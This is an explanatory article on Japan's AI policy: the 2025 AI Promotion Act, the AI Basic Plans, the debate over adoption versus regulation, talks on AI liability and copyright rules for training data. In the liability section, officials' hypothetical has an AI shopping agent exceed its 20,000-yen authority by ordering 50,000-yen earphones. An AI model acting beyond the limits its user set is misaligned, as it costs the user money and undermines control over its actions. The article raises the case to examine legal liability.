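# Should Japan put AI adoption ahead of precaution to become "the most AI-friendly country"?

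## What does "the most AI-friendly country" mean, and how did it become law?

"The most AI-friendly country in the world" is a policy goal of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, and since 2025 of the Japanese government. It means a country where companies, researchers, public bodies and ordinary people can develop and use artificial intelligence more easily than anywhere else. Much of the policy rests on two laws. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed on 28 May 2025, sets the direction of state policy and has no penalties. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, an earlier provision, lets developers train AI on other people's works without permission, within limits. In November 2026 the government set out a plan to add duties and penalties for providers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

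### The slogan in the party's papers

The LDP started writing AI policy soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Two members of the House of Representatives led the work. Takuya Hirai headed the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, and Masaaki Taira chaired its AI project team. Akihisa Shiozaki was the team's executive director in the summer of 2023 and presented its proposals in public, according to a CNET Japan article translated by nishio as *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. The team published its first AI White Paper in April 2023, calling for a new national strategy, a central body to run it and stronger foundations for AI development. On 9 May the team took its proposals to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, according to a party news item translated by nishio as *AI web3 White Paper*.

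A year later, on 11 April 2024, the phrase appeared on the title page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024*. The Japanese original, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024*, uses *sekaiichi AI furendorī na kuni*, roughly "the world's number one AI-friendly country", with "friendly" borrowed from English. Taira's team explained the phrase as a country with the best understanding of AI and the easiest conditions for research, development and deployment.

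Half of the 2024 paper was about competitiveness. The team wanted public money for data centres, better state AI computing facilities, an AI-capable successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, and a plan for opening government data to developers. The other half was about safety. The team treated the two as one programme, reasoning that people would use AI more if it was safe, and that more research would in turn produce better safety technology.

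For safety, the team proposed a mix of soft law and "minimum necessary hard law". Soft law means guidelines and principles that the state expects organisations to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring, while hard law means duties that the state can enforce. Most businesses would assess and reduce their own risks under voluntary guidelines, but the team wanted legislation for models with extremely high risks. This built on a proposal for binding rules that volunteers from its working group had drafted that February. To the team that coined the slogan, "friendly" therefore meant having few binding rules and aiming them at the most dangerous systems.

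### From guidelines to a statute

Until 2025 Japan governed AI almost entirely through soft law, or guidance that is not legally binding. A timeline by CSIS (2025), the Washington think tank, begins with the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The ministries for communications and for industry then issued several sets of guidance, followed by the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, which they updated in March 2025. The 2024 guidelines apply to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. Their ten common principles include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, but the guidelines provide no way to enforce them.

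In July 2024 the government set up a study group under its AI Strategy Council to consider whether Japan needed a law. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo engineering professor, chaired both bodies. The group heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, Meta and the city of Kobe, and left copyright to the agencies already studying it. The government drew up its bill from AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the resulting interim report of 4 February 2025.

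The panel started from two weaknesses, low use of AI and public distrust of it. According to government figures, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, 46.8% used it at work in Japan and 84.7% in the United States. In a survey of 17 countries, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, which was about the middle of the range. The panel concluded that Japan had to make AI more transparent and trustworthy to get people to use it, which was close to the reasoning in the LDP's paper.

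The panel then compared penalties and guidelines. Penalties let public bodies compel compliance, but they can hold back the field they cover, and they take time to legislate because a rule that restricts people's rights must have a clear scope. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on businesses' voluntary cooperation. The panel also argued that because Japanese companies have a reputation for strict compliance, a new regulation might make them hesitate over research and services it did not forbid. The panel offered no measurements of this effect, although much of its caution rests on it. It recommended respecting voluntary action and keeping legal regulation for problems that companies could not be expected to solve on their own.

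The panel still saw reasons to pass a statute. A central body for AI policy needed legal authority to ask other parts of government for cooperation. The panel also wanted the state to investigate how companies develop and use AI, and to establish the facts after serious incidents, which it could not do without the companies' help. Because foreign firms supply most of the generative AI that people in Japan use, the panel wanted any rules to cover them explicitly. It also thought that a legal duty has some effect on businesses at home and abroad even without a penalty. The interim report therefore argued for a law that imposed obligations but no sanctions.

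Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for science and technology policy, told the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025 that the government had based its bill on the panel's work, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Act had passed the week before. The Cabinet Office's page about the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives the same two reasons as the panel: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens worry about the risks. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September.

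### What the AI Promotion Act contains

The slogan appears in the government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, but not in the statute itself. The summary gives the aim as being "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Japanese text on the same sheet doesn't use the word "friendly" and instead refers to the country where AI is easiest to develop and use, as the expert panel had put it.

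Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan is to keep its own capacity for AI research, make its AI industry more competitive, promote AI from basic research to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. One paragraph deals with harm, recognising that improper development or use can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and requires measures such as transparency in response.

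To carry this out, the Act creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters within the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, the national strategy required by Article 18, and the Cabinet then decides on it. Under Article 25, the headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask anyone else for cooperation when it finds a particular need.

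Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The duty to endeavor is unusual because it makes adoption itself something the law expects of companies. The duty to cooperate gives the state a basis for inquiries. The definition of these businesses does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign firms, but the Act has no special procedure for reaching a company without an office in Japan.

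Two further articles deal with risk. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The headquarters issued guidelines on "ensuring appropriateness" in AI research, development and use on 19 December 2025, and these are themselves soft law. Article 16 requires the state to gather information on AI trends, analyse cases where AI has infringed people's rights and interests, consider countermeasures, and give guidance, advice and information to businesses and others.

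The Act provides for no fines, licences, bans or orders to withdraw a product. It also does not single out powerful models, so it lacks the binding rules for them that the LDP's team had wanted in 2024. Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social change, and to take further measures if it finds them necessary, but sets no deadline.

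### What happens when an AI system harms people

Suppose a company sells employers a system that scores job applicants. The system marks down people with disabilities, and the company trained it on applicants' personal data without their consent.

The Act does not oblige companies to report incidents, so the government would first have to learn of one from complaints, press reports or its own research. It could then open an inquiry under Article 16 and ask the company how the system worked and what data went into it. Article 7 would oblige the company to cooperate, but if it refused, officials could not fine it or search its offices under the Act.

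The government could analyse the case, with or without the company's help, and advise the company to correct the system. It could also warn employers and the public. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also name an offending business if it considers this necessary. Publicity is the strongest pressure available under the Act, and its effect depends on how much the company values its reputation in Japan. Officials could not order the company to stop selling the system, and the Act gives rejected applicants no right to compensation.

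Everyone would turn to older laws for that. The expert panel's table of AI risks matches biased hiring decisions with employment law, the Civil Code, the personal information law and the law against disability discrimination. Applicants could sue for damages under the Civil Code. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, could look into the training data. It may be hard to settle whether the developer or the employer should pay, and the government has since committed to examining how civil liability for AI accidents should work.

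Other harms lead to other statutes, as a selection from the panel's table shows:

| Harm | Existing laws in the interim report |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car malfunctions and injures someone | Road vehicle law, Product Liability Act, Civil Code, car accident compensation law |
| Someone makes a sexual deepfake or imitates a voice to commit fraud | Penal Code, Civil Code, child pornography law, law on online platforms |
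| Someone uses generative AI to write a computer virus | Penal Code, law against unauthorised computer access |
| A chatbot gives false information that misleads a user | Civil Code (tort and contract) |
| A person absorbed in conversations with an AI takes their own life | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
| Humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence | None |

The older laws already cover some misuse of AI. The panel listed Japanese cases that fell under existing criminal law, including pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, a virus written with generative AI, and a fraud built around an AI-generated woman. All of them involve a person who set out to do wrong. The panel's table has much less at the bottom, where the harm comes from the behaviour of the system itself.

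### The two AI Basic Plans

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) puts the slogan in the heading of its first chapter, making a party's catchphrase the stated aim of the national strategy. The plan repeats the expert panel's reasoning that people in Japan did not yet use AI much in daily life and work, and that investment trailed even that of some smaller economies. The government wanted a cycle in which people try AI first, their use produces data and experience, and developers use both to build better systems. The role of risk management in this cycle was to dispel the anxiety that kept people from trying AI.

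The plan had three principles: promoting innovation while mitigating risks, responding flexibly to change, and treating domestic and foreign policy together. Its practical steps included providing generative AI to central government staff, reviewing regulations that hindered AI, and roughly doubling the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI safety. The government also planned to change the rules on consent to the use of personal data to make AI development easier.

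Five months later, on 19 May 2026, the Liberal Democratic Party released its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). After three years under the slogan "the world's most AI-friendly society", the subcommittee of the party's digital headquarters that drafted the paper proposed a new national goal, an "AI-driven nation". It did so because of the spread of agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks without instructions at every step, and it wanted government and industry to redesign their work around such systems. The subcommittee also thought that Japan had to stop waiting for a serious accident before beginning legislation, and it asked the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for bad-faith companies that ignore requests under Article 16.

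The government revised its plan in July, well before the yearly revision was due. The Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) drops the slogan from the chapter heading but keeps the aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country. Much of the rest follows the party's May paper. Agentic AI is now the main subject. "AI Sovereignty" has become an objective, which both party and government define as avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company, without trying to make everything in Japan. A fourth principle, "trial, learning and iteration", encourages organisations to experiment without waiting for certainty or precedent. In April, Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* cited a Kyodo report that the LDP wanted 1 trillion yen over five years for AI in science, with the goal to be included in the summer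 revision, but the second plan contains no such commitment.

By the end of the first half-year, the government had made its own generative AI service available to 180,000 public employees, but it acknowledged that Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. The change to the personal data rules also became law in 2026. It lets organisations pass personal data to others without the person's consent if the recipients use it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. Those who break the conditions face penalties.

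The government wrote about risk more urgently than it had in December, describing the dangers as increasingly complex and serious. It named autonomous cyberattacks, blurred responsibility and the effects of agentic AI on employment. It promised more public advice services for people harmed by AI and measures to protect young users. It also promised to review existing systems "proactively and continuously", expressly including the AI Promotion Act, which was then little more than a year old. The second plan did not include the penalties under Article 16 that the party had requested.

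## What is the case for putting adoption first, and what do its critics say?

Supporters of putting adoption first argue that Japan is ageing and needs AI to do work for which it cannot find people, yet uses AI less than comparable countries do. They blame the low use on companies' fear of new rules and the public's fear of the technology, and they expect light rules to raise it. The evidence that Japan needs AI and uses relatively little of it is fairly good, but the evidence that rules are the obstacle is thin. Critics also object that a law without penalties or remedies leaves people harmed by AI to deal with the harm themselves.

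### The economic argument

In its 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party calls Japan a "challenge-frontier nation". It argues that a shrinking and ageing population, labour shortages and worn-out infrastructure give Japan more to gain than any other country from automation and remote operation. In one ordinary Japanese city, for example, checking which crops farmers had planted took about 300 people and 2,100 hours, but only about 40 people and 320 hours with satellite images and AI, according to government figures in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

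The expert panel behind the AI Promotion Act compared Japan with other countries. A newer survey compares industries within Japan. In July 2025 a Japanese research institute asked 96,156 workers online whether their employer had introduced generative AI. The Cabinet Office presented the results by industry in October 2026, as 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) reported:

| Industry | Workers whose workplace uses or is testing generative AI |
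|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health, care and welfare | 8.9% |

These percentages are based on a broad definition of adoption, which includes trials and workplaces where only volunteers use AI. They also date from before the Act took full effect in September 2025, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

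The industries with the worst labour shortages are near the bottom of the table. That supports the claim that Japan is missing an opportunity, but it also suggests a cause other than law, since a system that writes text helps a programmer more readily than a care worker or a lorry driver. Japanese use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude was similarly split in February 2026. It was above the world average in computing and office work and below it in transport and food service. The Cabinet Office cautioned that these usage data do not directly measure adoption or productivity.

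The claim that rules hold back AI use rests largely on the panel's view that law-abiding Japanese companies would react to a new regulation by avoiding even what it allowed. In the public consultation on the panel's draft report, the electronics industry association JEITA objected to part of that reasoning, arguing that the habits of Japanese firms should not be the starting point because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. Japan also had no AI law with penalties while it was falling behind, so such penalties cannot have caused the gap, although the expectation of future rules might have played some part.

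In one paper, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party lists the obstacles to AI adoption at small firms as executives' poor understanding of AI, a shortage of staff who can introduce it and a lack of money. It adds that existing subsidies are hard to use for AI projects. The party does not list regulation as an obstacle, and elsewhere in the paper it counts Japan's rules on data use as a comparative advantage.

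There is better evidence against older rules that require a person to do something. An estate agent who uses an AI voice to read out the key terms of a property deal must still have a licensed agent present. At least two doctors must read the images from municipal health screening. Such rules directly limit what AI can save, but they have nothing to do with whether an AI law carries penalties. Removing them may not be enough. An earlier review covered rules requiring visual inspection or a permanent human presence, and ministries have completed about 99% of the changes they considered necessary. The government now wants a further review that takes AI as its starting point.

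If people avoid AI because they fear it, stricter rules might increase use. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, told the panel that many companies worried about unstable quality and that adoption urgently required better safety. An individual commenter thought that use was low because AI was unreliable and the Japanese public knew it. The minutes of the panel's February 2025 meeting, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record one member's warning that a single serious incident could suddenly frighten people off. These comments don't prove that penalties would reassure anyone, but the argument that light rules raise use assumes that fear of regulation holds back adoption more than fear of AI does.

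### What supporters wanted from the 2025 law

Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the panel, told ministers in December 2024 that AI would raise productivity and help with social problems, and that Japan should avoid excessive regulation but still take necessary measures. These included state guidelines, technology against disinformation, investigations of malicious cases and monitoring of the main AI companies. He rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law. According to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he thought combining flexible guidance, a strong central body and some power to investigate might create the most advanced system in the world.

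Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, was represented on the study group by Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC. The minutes do not attribute members' remarks, but at each meeting a member spoke for business. In December, the member said the state should rely on existing laws and guidelines, identify the risks they miss in each industry, and only then discuss binding rules. The member also wanted government to set goals and leave the details to each industry, and praised the draft for its consideration for companies. In February, a member declared the business world's support for the final version.

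The Japan Association of New Economy objected more bluntly to penalties, telling the panel that they could discourage research and innovation and that the law should rely on duties instead. It also complained that companies could not tell which uses of AI counted as inappropriate. It asked the government to lead society towards agreement on this, a request for clearer rules that is compatible with stricter ones.

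SoftBank, the telecoms and investment group, had mixed interests. It supported the panel's direction and asked that any new regulation rest on evidence of need, to avoid discouraging innovation. It also opposed applying new requirements retroactively to models that had taken a long time to train. But it warned that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into grey areas, driving out Japanese competitors, and it called for foreign and Japanese companies to be regulated consistently. It also wanted a certification system with criteria such as cultural fit and the location of data and infrastructure, which would tend to favour domestic suppliers.

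Google and the Japan Patent Attorneys Association endorsed the aim of making Japan the easiest country for AI research and deployment, and Microsoft praised the voluntary guidelines. Support was broad among the organisations that responded, but they did not all want the same thing from a light law.

### Adoption first in practice

By 2026 the government was pursuing the policy mainly by using AI in its own work and changing older laws. On 30 October the Digital Agency began testing an application that searches past answers and drafts replies to questions in the Diet. The agency hopes to reduce civil servants' long working hours, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. Officials still finalise the answers and make the policy decisions.

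A week earlier, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara had opened a new council on AI and digital reform. He asked ministers to describe an AI-based society in 2030, set out principles for regulatory reform, and plan faster deployment, all by the end of the year. The Prime Minister's Office reported that stronger AI governance would follow in the new year, although Kihara also told the minister for AI strategy to proceed with a review of the AI Promotion Act. According to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (春夏冬, 2026), the government invited companies to report regulatory obstacles by 30 October.

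Under the November draft principles, organisations would normally use AI wherever tests confirm that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. People should be able to know when AI is involved and to ask for human help, and those who cannot or do not want to use it should still receive the services they need. The principles are the clearest official statement yet of what putting adoption first means. Because AI would have to pass a test before being preferred, much will depend on who carries out the test.

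The hardest cases involve work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A tax accountant who drafts a return with AI raises few problems, but a company that sells the public an AI replacement for a tax accountant may break the law. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry set a precedent with guidelines on legal services to businesses. AI tools for research, document review and similar tasks are generally lawful if their makers take steps against misuse and do not design them for disputes. Tools that draft court filings or settlement agreements may still fall under the ban on unlicensed legal practice. In October the party Nippon Ishin no Kai asked for similar guidelines covering tax accountants, patent attorneys and other professions by the end of the year. The government considers it unacceptable to carelessly substitute AI for professionals where this endangers what the law protects,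 such as life, property and trust in institutions.

In its wider review, the government intends to examine more than 16,000 laws and other rules for barriers to AI (Ziegler, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). A separate body, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, took up AI in the licensed professions and self-driving taxis on 27 November and expects to report around May 2027 (日本時事新聞, *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始*, 2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked the council to focus on conditions in which companies can take on new challenges (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

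Ministers also defend the programme as a matter of national independence. In June 2026, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*). He was arguing for the bill that relaxed consent rules for personal data.

The government has not yet decided how to judge success. A working group that includes Matsuo is due to choose indicators for the AI Basic Plan by the end of March 2027. The group is considering how to measure changes in the way organisations work, which counting installations would not show. Akiko Murakami, who heads the Japan AISI, told a government committee in October that introducing AI was a means and not an end.

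### What the public told the panel

The panel took comments on its draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557. According to the results that AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 released, 38 companies and other organisations sent 340 of them, and 1,868 individuals sent the other 4,217.

Many individuals thought existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and wanted regulation with penalties. They asked for compulsory disclosure of training data, watermarks on AI-generated images and a place on the panel for people whose works developers use. One suggested that if so many people were anxious about generative AI, Japan should aim to be the country least anxious about it. Organisations worried more about the burden of investigations and certification.

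The consultation shows what objections people had, but the number of comments cannot show how many Japanese share them. The commenters selected themselves, and people with a grievance or a commercial interest have more reason to write. A poll would put the same questions to a sample meant to resemble the population. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, took the number of comments as proof of strong public interest, and the number supports little beyond that.

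The 17-country survey in the panel's report is a better guide to general opinion. Most Japanese respondents wanted regulation, which suggests that concern went well beyond the commenters. But a government cannot tell from a general wish for regulation whether people want labels, fines or bans.

The panel's staff said their revisions after the consultation did not change the report's substance. They responded to the demand for penalties by promising guidelines on harmful outputs and transparency, and added examples to show that criminal law already dealt with misuse. They also pointed to a passage that left open the possibility of rules for AI likely to cause serious harm. Most other objections received a standard reply that the government would bear them in mind.

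### Are existing laws enough?

Panel members themselves raised discrimination as one of the weak points. In December 2024 one member criticised the use of AI in hiring, which can produce discriminatory results without sound scientific evidence. The member was particularly worried about systems said to read emotions from faces, and noted that the EU's AI law bans them in workplaces and schools in principle. The member also noted that international principles Japan had helped to write give people a way to challenge AI decisions that go against them. Japanese recruiters did not appear to follow those principles. The member wanted ministries to inspect current practice and enforce existing law at once, then legislate where they found gaps.

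The panel responded by adding labour law to its table of statutes that already covered AI risks. In November 2026, News On Japan reported that a growing number of large companies were using AI to interview graduates, partly to make assessments fairer. An applicant who suspects that an AI assessment was unfair must still find out how the system reached its result before any of the listed laws can help.

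Individual commenters said that voluntary guidelines had failed to stop deepfake pornography, threats and confusion. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content and disclosure of who had made a deepfake. A group representing anime workers asked the panel to recognise that voice imitation harms ordinary people as well as celebrities. The panel replied that the Penal Code and other laws applied. It added a mention of labelling duties to its report but did not propose any. Criminal law can punish a person whom the police identify, but it does less to make the supplier of an image generator prevent the abuse. One commenter feared that many victims would give up because they could not afford to sue.

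A consumer representative on the panel also called for strict legal regulation of fraud, citing fake online shops, investment scams that use deepfakes, and advertising that steers people without their knowledge. The national association of consumer affairs counsellors wanted the same rules for domestic and foreign companies. Another panel member, however, judged that combining existing statutes with a new framework law was the best policy for the time being, provided that the government kept checking whether it worked.

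Both houses of the Diet adopted supplementary resolutions when they passed the bill, and the Cabinet Office publishes these with the Act. The houses can use such resolutions to press ministers to act, but the resolutions are not binding and cannot create penalties or a right to compensation. Critics continued to object to the Act's lack of penalties, and on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to introduce some, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

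### The talks on liability

Penalties alone would not compensate anyone. On 24 November 2026 another panel, with 12 members led by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, began work on who should pay when AI causes a loss. Akihisa Shiozaki, by then state minister for digital transformation, asked it for a framework that would not leave a "vacuum of responsibility", according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

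Officials gave the panel an example in which a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and lets it make payments. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts. One company developed the ordering function and another runs the service. The panel must consider whether the sale is valid, and the officials did not propose an answer.

The Civil Code has rules for human agents. A contract made within the agent's authority binds the customer. If the agent exceeds that authority, the customer may still have to pay if the shop had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. It is unclear how far these rules apply to AI agents, because an AI system cannot hold legal rights or duties. The shop may have had no way of knowing about the 20,000-yen limit, and the customer may have been unable to stop the order.

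日本時事新聞 reported that the panel would also consider product liability, insurance, accident investigations and which records AI systems should keep. Records matter because a victim normally has to prove what caused the loss, and outsiders cannot easily see how an AI system reached a decision. 정 (2026) reports in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* that the government also plans to clarify liability and redress for accidents involving AI-driven robots.

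The government has accepted part of the critics' case by opening these talks. Officials acknowledged that AI agents may create situations that current law was not generally written to handle, and wanted to discuss these situations before particular services appear. This is more cautious than the reply in early 2025 that existing law already covered misuse.

Even a clear rule on compensation helps only people who know they have suffered a loss. On 26 November, staff of the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, presented an outline report on AI that influences what people buy. They argued that the effects can build up over many conversations, and that consumers may neither notice them nor obtain redress later. They therefore want protections that do not depend on anyone recognising the harm first, and plan to examine what Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act could contribute.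 日本時事新聞's *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を* (2026) reported that they also acknowledged that research on the size and causes of the effect is still at an early stage. The outline does not yet specify what companies would have to do.

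## May AI developers train on Japanese works without permission?

Developers usually may, because Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone, including for-profit companies, copy works to train AI without asking or paying the copyright owners. The permission does not apply if the developer also wants the model to reproduce the creative expression in those works, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. It also does not cover the text and images that the finished model produces. Scholars disagree about what counts as unreasonable harm, and newspapers, publishers and artists want developers to ask first.

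### How Article 30-4 works

A developer who loads a picture or an article into a computer for training makes a copy of it. Japan's Copyright Act requires the owner's permission for copying, even if the copy never leaves the company, unless an exception applies. In 2009 the Diet passed an exception for computer analysis of information. No other country had one at the time, according to *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* by Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Waseda University law professor who helped write the official guidance on the subject.

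The 2009 provision covered little more than recording and adapting works. In 2017 a government committee recommended considering exceptions that would let organisations share training data, and this contributed to the copyright reform of 2018, according to the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters. The Diet replaced the old provision with Article 30-4, which allows use "in any way", so a developer can now also pass a dataset of other people's works to someone else.

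Anyone relying on the article must have a purpose other than enjoying the work. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* defines enjoying a work as satisfying an intellectual or emotional desire by reading, watching or listening to it, as a person does when reading a manga. Extracting statistical patterns from a million manga pages is data analysis, which the article names as an example of non-enjoyment use. The copying must also stay within what the purpose requires.

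Even then, the permission does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Courts must consider the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of its use.

In Japan, copyright owners cannot opt out of training, and developers do not need lawful access to a work before copying it. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that EU law differs on both points. Ueno has described Japan as a "paradise" for machine learning since the 2010s, though he applies the term only to training, not to a model's output.

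### The 2024 guidance and three cases

When generative AI spread in 2023, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, had a subcommittee of its advisory council examine the article. The subcommittee received 24,938 public comments, 73 of them from organisations, and published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* on 15 March 2024. In a cover note, it said the document gave its view at that time, had no legal force and could be revised as court cases accumulated.

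Article 30-4 normally allows a developer to collect millions of pictures from public websites to train a general image generator, even if an illustrator objects. A court may treat it as one sign that the developer wanted copies if the generator produces pictures close to the originals "remarkably frequently", but occasional close matches alone do not show this. An earlier draft lacked the word "remarkably". Ueno asked for a change because developers might otherwise think they had to prevent frequent copies to keep the exception.

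The article can still apply when a developer trains on pirated pictures. But a company that knowingly does so is more likely to be liable for infringement, according to a one-page summary of the guidance on the website of Masaaki Taira, who led the LDP's early AI work.

Under the guidance, however, Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer trains an existing model further on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce their creative expression. The developer is analysing data but also wants users to enjoy the illustrator's work, and the article does not cover training that has both purposes. Further training on a small amount of data may have the same result even if the developer does not plan to copy.

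Copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi reads the article differently. He thinks data analysis always passes that part of the test because the article names it as a non-enjoyment use. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, deals with analysis that shows users small parts of the original works.

Imitation of style divided the subcommittee more sharply. Copyright protects an illustrator's concrete expression but not their style. Suppose that, after the further training, the model produces thousands of new pictures in the illustrator's style, none of which reproduces an actual drawing, and clients stop commissioning the illustrator. Most members thought the proviso would not apply, because the illustrator would have lost business but no interest that copyright protects. Several others thought the "interests of the copyright owner" could extend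 beyond damage from infringement to include this lost demand. After intense debate, the subcommittee included the minority opinion in the main text alongside the majority's, which it did on no other issue.

Ueno sides with the majority. A programmer may study a competitor's software under Article 30-4 and write a rival program using its unprotected ideas, even if the competitor loses sales. He sees no reason to treat pictures differently, and worries that the minority's reading would discourage specialised models. His argument fits the rest of copyright law well, but the minority can point out that the proviso mentions the owner's interests, not infringement. Echi and some other scholars also think the proviso could cover training aimed at one creator.

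In practice, it may be hard to tell style from expression. According to the summary on Taira's website, works by one creator can share creative expression, and training only on those works may show a purpose of enjoying that expression. A recurring character would be an example of shared expression.

The proviso in Article 30-4 clearly applies to a database that its owner sells for data analysis, so a developer who copies one without paying cannot rely on the article. The same may be true if a newspaper sells a data feed of its archive and a developer avoids the fee by collecting the same material from the newspaper's web pages.

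Blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, has a more limited effect. Many sites list the pages crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt. If the owner of a site with such a block has also sold or licensed such data before, a court might infer that it plans to sell an analysis database. A developer who gets round the block and collects large amounts of data may then fall under the proviso. Critics objected, in a comment on the draft hosted by Meiji University, that the subcommittee had gone too far into hypothetical disputes on this point and that courts should interpret the article when real cases arose.

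Ueno stresses that this protection is narrow. The owner must have shown creativity in selecting or arranging the database's contents, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce that creativity. The owner could then sue over the database, and perhaps ask a court to stop the collection in advance, but could not sue over the individual articles on this ground. An illustrator who has a robots.txt file but no database to sell gains almost nothing from this protection. In July 2024 the agency published a checklist telling rights holders that they could legally prevent training by having their works sold in a training dataset. Ueno fears that this advice will mislead people about what they can prevent.

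The wider disagreement is over whether the proviso covers anything beyond such databases. Before 2018, the law excluded only databases made for analysis from the exception. Ueno argues that the Diet meant to expand the exception, so copying that was lawful before the change should still be lawful. Echi disagrees, and the subcommittee left the question open.

### What the finished model produces

If an image generator produces a picture that resembles a published illustration and a user sells prints of it, lawful training does not protect the user from a copyright claim. The illustrator must show similarity and reliance, as in any other copyright case.

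To count as similar, the new picture must share the original's creative expression, not just its subject or style. Reliance means that someone based the new picture on the original, so a person who independently draws the same picture has not infringed. The guidance generally presumes reliance if the AI model trained on the original, even if the user had never seen it. The user may be able to rebut this presumption by showing that technical safeguards prevent the model from reproducing its training material.

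According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), the illustrator can seek damages and an order to stop, and the user may face criminal penalties. Generating a picture for private viewing is normally allowed.

This test gives artists a remedy against copies. But to use the presumption of reliance, they need to know what the model was trained on, and developers seldom disclose that.

### Newspapers, publishers and the defenders of the exception

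AI search services have caused the sharpest conflict with newspapers. These services look up current web pages and summarise them to answer a user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In July 2024 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association accused them of free riding on reporting. It argued that AI answers can replace articles, whereas search engines direct readers to them, and it wanted companies to obtain publishers' consent.

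The Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, at the Tokyo District Court in August 2025. It accused the company of copying about 119,000 articles and claimed about 2.2 billion yen. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun filed a joint suit later that month, each claiming the same amount. They alleged that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt instructions and had attributed false information to their articles.

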